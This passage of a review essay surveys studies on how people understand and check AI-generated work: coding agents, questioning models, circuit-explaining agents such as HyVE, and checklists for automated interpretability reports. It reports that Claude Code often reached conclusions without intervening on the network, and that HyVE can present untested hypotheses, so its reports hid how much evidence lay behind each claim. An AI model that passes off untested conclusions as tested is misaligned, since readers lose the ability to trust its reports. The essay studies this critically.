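People can also fail to understand work that is nominally their own. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. With the agent,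 weaker programmers' code was also as accurate as stronger programmers' code, so nobody could tell from the finished program who understood it.

The students with the agent did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen if someone changed a piece of the code. This exception matters for interpretability, where predicting the effect of a change is one of the best tests of understanding. But each student answered at most three such questions, and the snippet was on the screen, so the result is weak evidence that students who use an agent keep this kind of understanding.

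### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can catch a language model's mistakes by questioning it. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, with two possible answers each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. They made a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

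Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting them (p = 0.007). In 72 cases, participants answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the model's replies to them supported the right answer. Participants would have found it much harder to detect the error if the model had given a consistent but wrong account.

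Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits the debugging experiment by Alaboudi and LaToza, in which programmers did well when given a wrong hypothesis along with the right one.

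In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched, even when it was wrong. Their final answers were right 73 to 74% of the time, while GPT-4's were right 75% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

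Recchia and colleagues interpret the rising confidence as confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This can happen without any wish to agree with the model. If five of an answer's six steps are correct, someone who checks the easiest steps will mostly find that they are correct. A report on a circuit could be convincing for the same reason if its measurements of every component were accurate but its conclusion about what one of them does was wrong.

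### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called HyVE that produces reports of this kind. It starts with a circuit that someone has already located and examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to record the component's activity, then states a hypothesis about the component's role and designs an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three.

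One small network reads a series of letters and, after each letter, outputs the fraction so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE found that an early component behaved differently on "x" than on other letters, and proposed that it was an "x" detector. To test this, it planned to copy the component's activity from an "x" to another letter, and vice versa. If the proposal is right, copying the activity from "x" to "c" should make the rest of the network treat "c" as an "x", changing the output to 1, 1 and 2/3.

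This network comes from the benchmark that Khan and colleagues assembled, which has 84 circuits with 163 components. Earlier researchers had compiled short programs into networks, then retrained the networks to look more like ordinary ones while keeping the same circuits. The original program therefore reveals what each component does. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Correct type of role (out of five) | Score for description of role (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
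|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common type would give the right answer 44% of the time, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are closer to what a reader would want, but even the best models lost about 40% of the available marks for them.

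In a sample of 17 components that people checked by hand, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed, but the tests were weaker. One agent studied a component that recognised individual spam words and hypothesised that it combined information from several earlier words. The agent planned to disrupt the component and see whether performance fell. Performance would fall whether the component recognised single words or combined several, so the test could show only that the component mattered. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but a test can be uninformative even when its code runs correctly.

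Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that used the same Claude model as HyVE but didn't follow its fixed steps. Claude Code described the whole task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Readers couldn't have told from the conclusions alone which reports were based on evidence about the network's mechanism.

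HyVE also tried to explain a circuit that Llama-3-8B learned in training and uses to add three numbers. It described eight of the ten components correctly when it used Claude, and six when it used GPT-5.4. When it used Gemini, which had given the best accounts of the artificial circuits, it described one correctly and seven incorrectly, often because it mistook activity that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result is a good reason not to assume that success on artificial circuits will carry over to natural ones.

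### Why agreement with published work can mislead

Researchers can check an agent's explanation of a natural circuit by comparing it with the one that humans published. Haklay and colleagues did this with an agent that used Claude Opus 4.1. The agent investigated the components of six published circuits, running about 14 tool calls on each, and GPT-5 judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation straight away did about as well.

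The agreement was hard to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for sentences such as the one about Mary and John, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. Yet it had not mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit, so it was not independent of the published account either. For the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

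The published account can also be inaccurate, as it was for the "previous-token head". An agent that described that head correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the published account.

To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results with noise. They shuffled each result at random and gave the agent the mixture

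(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α runs from 0 (all real) to 1 (all noise). An agent that relied only on memory should do equally well at every level. In fact, performance fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude must have been using the results.

Below 0.7 there was little change, which could mean that the agent was filling in damaged evidence from memory, or that the evidence was still readable. Suppose an experiment gives the name "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and shuffling moves this 0.8 to "table". With α at 0.7, "table" gets about 0.56 and "Mary" about 0.24, so a single experiment would point to the wrong word. But if the shuffling picks a different word each time, the right name will have a raised score in every experiment while the false peaks move, and an agent that compares several experiments could still find the pattern. The test therefore rules out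 pure memory but can't measure how much memory helped.

To distinguish memory from evidence more clearly, researchers could give the agent one attention head's results labeled with another head's number. An agent that relies on its memory of the published circuit would describe the head that normally has that number, while one that follows the evidence would describe the head that produced the results.

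Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what information it passes on. They averaged the resulting changes in the model's predictions to get a distance between the heads. A good explanation should group heads that are a short distance apart. Researchers' published groups scored better than random ones, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The check doesn't test whether a group's description is right, because a set of interchangeable heads would score just as well with a false label.

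### Whether automation removes bias

People might hope that automation will remove the biases that affect human researchers, because an AI agent has no reputation that depends on a favourite hypothesis and can test sixty random components almost as easily as one. A second agent can also repeat an analysis without knowing what the first concluded.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's number task, counting models with and without written reasoning separately. Like most of Wason's participants, every model ran more positive tests (ones its current guess allowed) than tests its guess excluded. Models that ran more tests their guess excluded tended to find the rule more often. Most of the rules were broad, the kind for which positive tests work poorly, and the models were from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result shows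 that automating a test doesn't by itself remove the preference for positive tests.

The preference was fairly easy to reduce. The average success rate of the six models that reasoned in writing rose from 42% to 56% when they were instructed to try the opposite of their last example, or to look for two complementary rules at once. Similar advice in lectures had not stopped the Oulu students from favouring the written requirements. Agent designers can also make a test compulsory, as in HyVE's fixed steps.

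They can also have a separate agent do the checking. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another runs the experiments, and a third checks the data and repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models. A model from a different company then reviews the work. Separate agents can still share blind spots, especially if they learned from the same papers, as Claude and GPT-5 had in the experiment by Haklay and colleagues.

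The opposing view is that automation moves the bias to the person who reads the report. The evidence for this view includes the freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers and the three reverse engineers who believed in an overflow that did not exist. Readers of papers by human researchers have the same problem, since they seldom repeat the experiments. But a human researcher has usually seen the raw results, including any that looked odd, and colleagues can ask about them. With an automated system, nobody may have looked at the raw results.

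The second view currently has better evidence, but it is incomplete because the agents have biases of their own. With automation, running controls and looking for counterexamples takes much less effort. Whether this leads to better explanations depends on whether someone requires the agent to run these checks and whether readers look at the results.

### What to ask for in an automated report

A reader can start by finding out which claims depend on an intervention, which on observation, and which on neither. For the "x" detector, the three parts of a typical claim need different evidence:

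| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The component affects the answer | The effect of removing it, beside the effect of removing similar components at random |
| It detects "x" | The outputs after copying its activity between "x" and other letters, in both directions |
| The agent discovered this by experiment | The explanation that the same model gives without any experimental results |

The report should also include the agent's failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping these visible to human reviewers, partly because code errors can leave a hypothesis untested. HyVE, for example, keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation when it reaches its limit without confirming one. A reader who saw only the final description could easily mistake that explanation for a tested result.

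An explanation that reports a result as a number should also give the baseline. Mechanist investigated how a small language model distinguishes facts from other people's beliefs, such as where the World Cup final is and where James wrongly thinks it is. Removing one attention head cut the model's accuracy about James's belief from 86% to 34%. Removing a different group of heads cut its accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised its accuracy about James's belief to 100%. Together, these results are much more convincing than either alone, since general damage to the model would have harmed both abilities. But Wang and colleagues write that accuracy about the facts "remains" at 71% after the first removal, although they give 78% as its starting level for the second. A reader needs to know whether the first removal left this accuracy unchanged or lowered it by seven percentage points.

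When an agent has explained hundreds of components, nobody can check every explanation, so it's better to check a random sample than the ones that look doubtful. If a quarter of the explanations are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one wrong explanation. Readers who check only what looks doubtful will miss explanations that are wrong but plausible, like DIRTY's label for the comparison function.

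For the claims that matter most, a reader can also ask for a test against a rival explanation, and write down their own guess before reading the agent's. The evidence on guessing first is mixed. The developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study seemed harder to mislead when they had read the code before the names. But in the study by Basque and colleagues, nine of the ten people with the highest understanding rates usually asked the model all their questions on their first visit to a function. Faster people score higher on that measure, and the researchers picked out these ten after seeing the results, so asking early may help someone get through a program quickly but still be a poor way to catch the model's mistakes.
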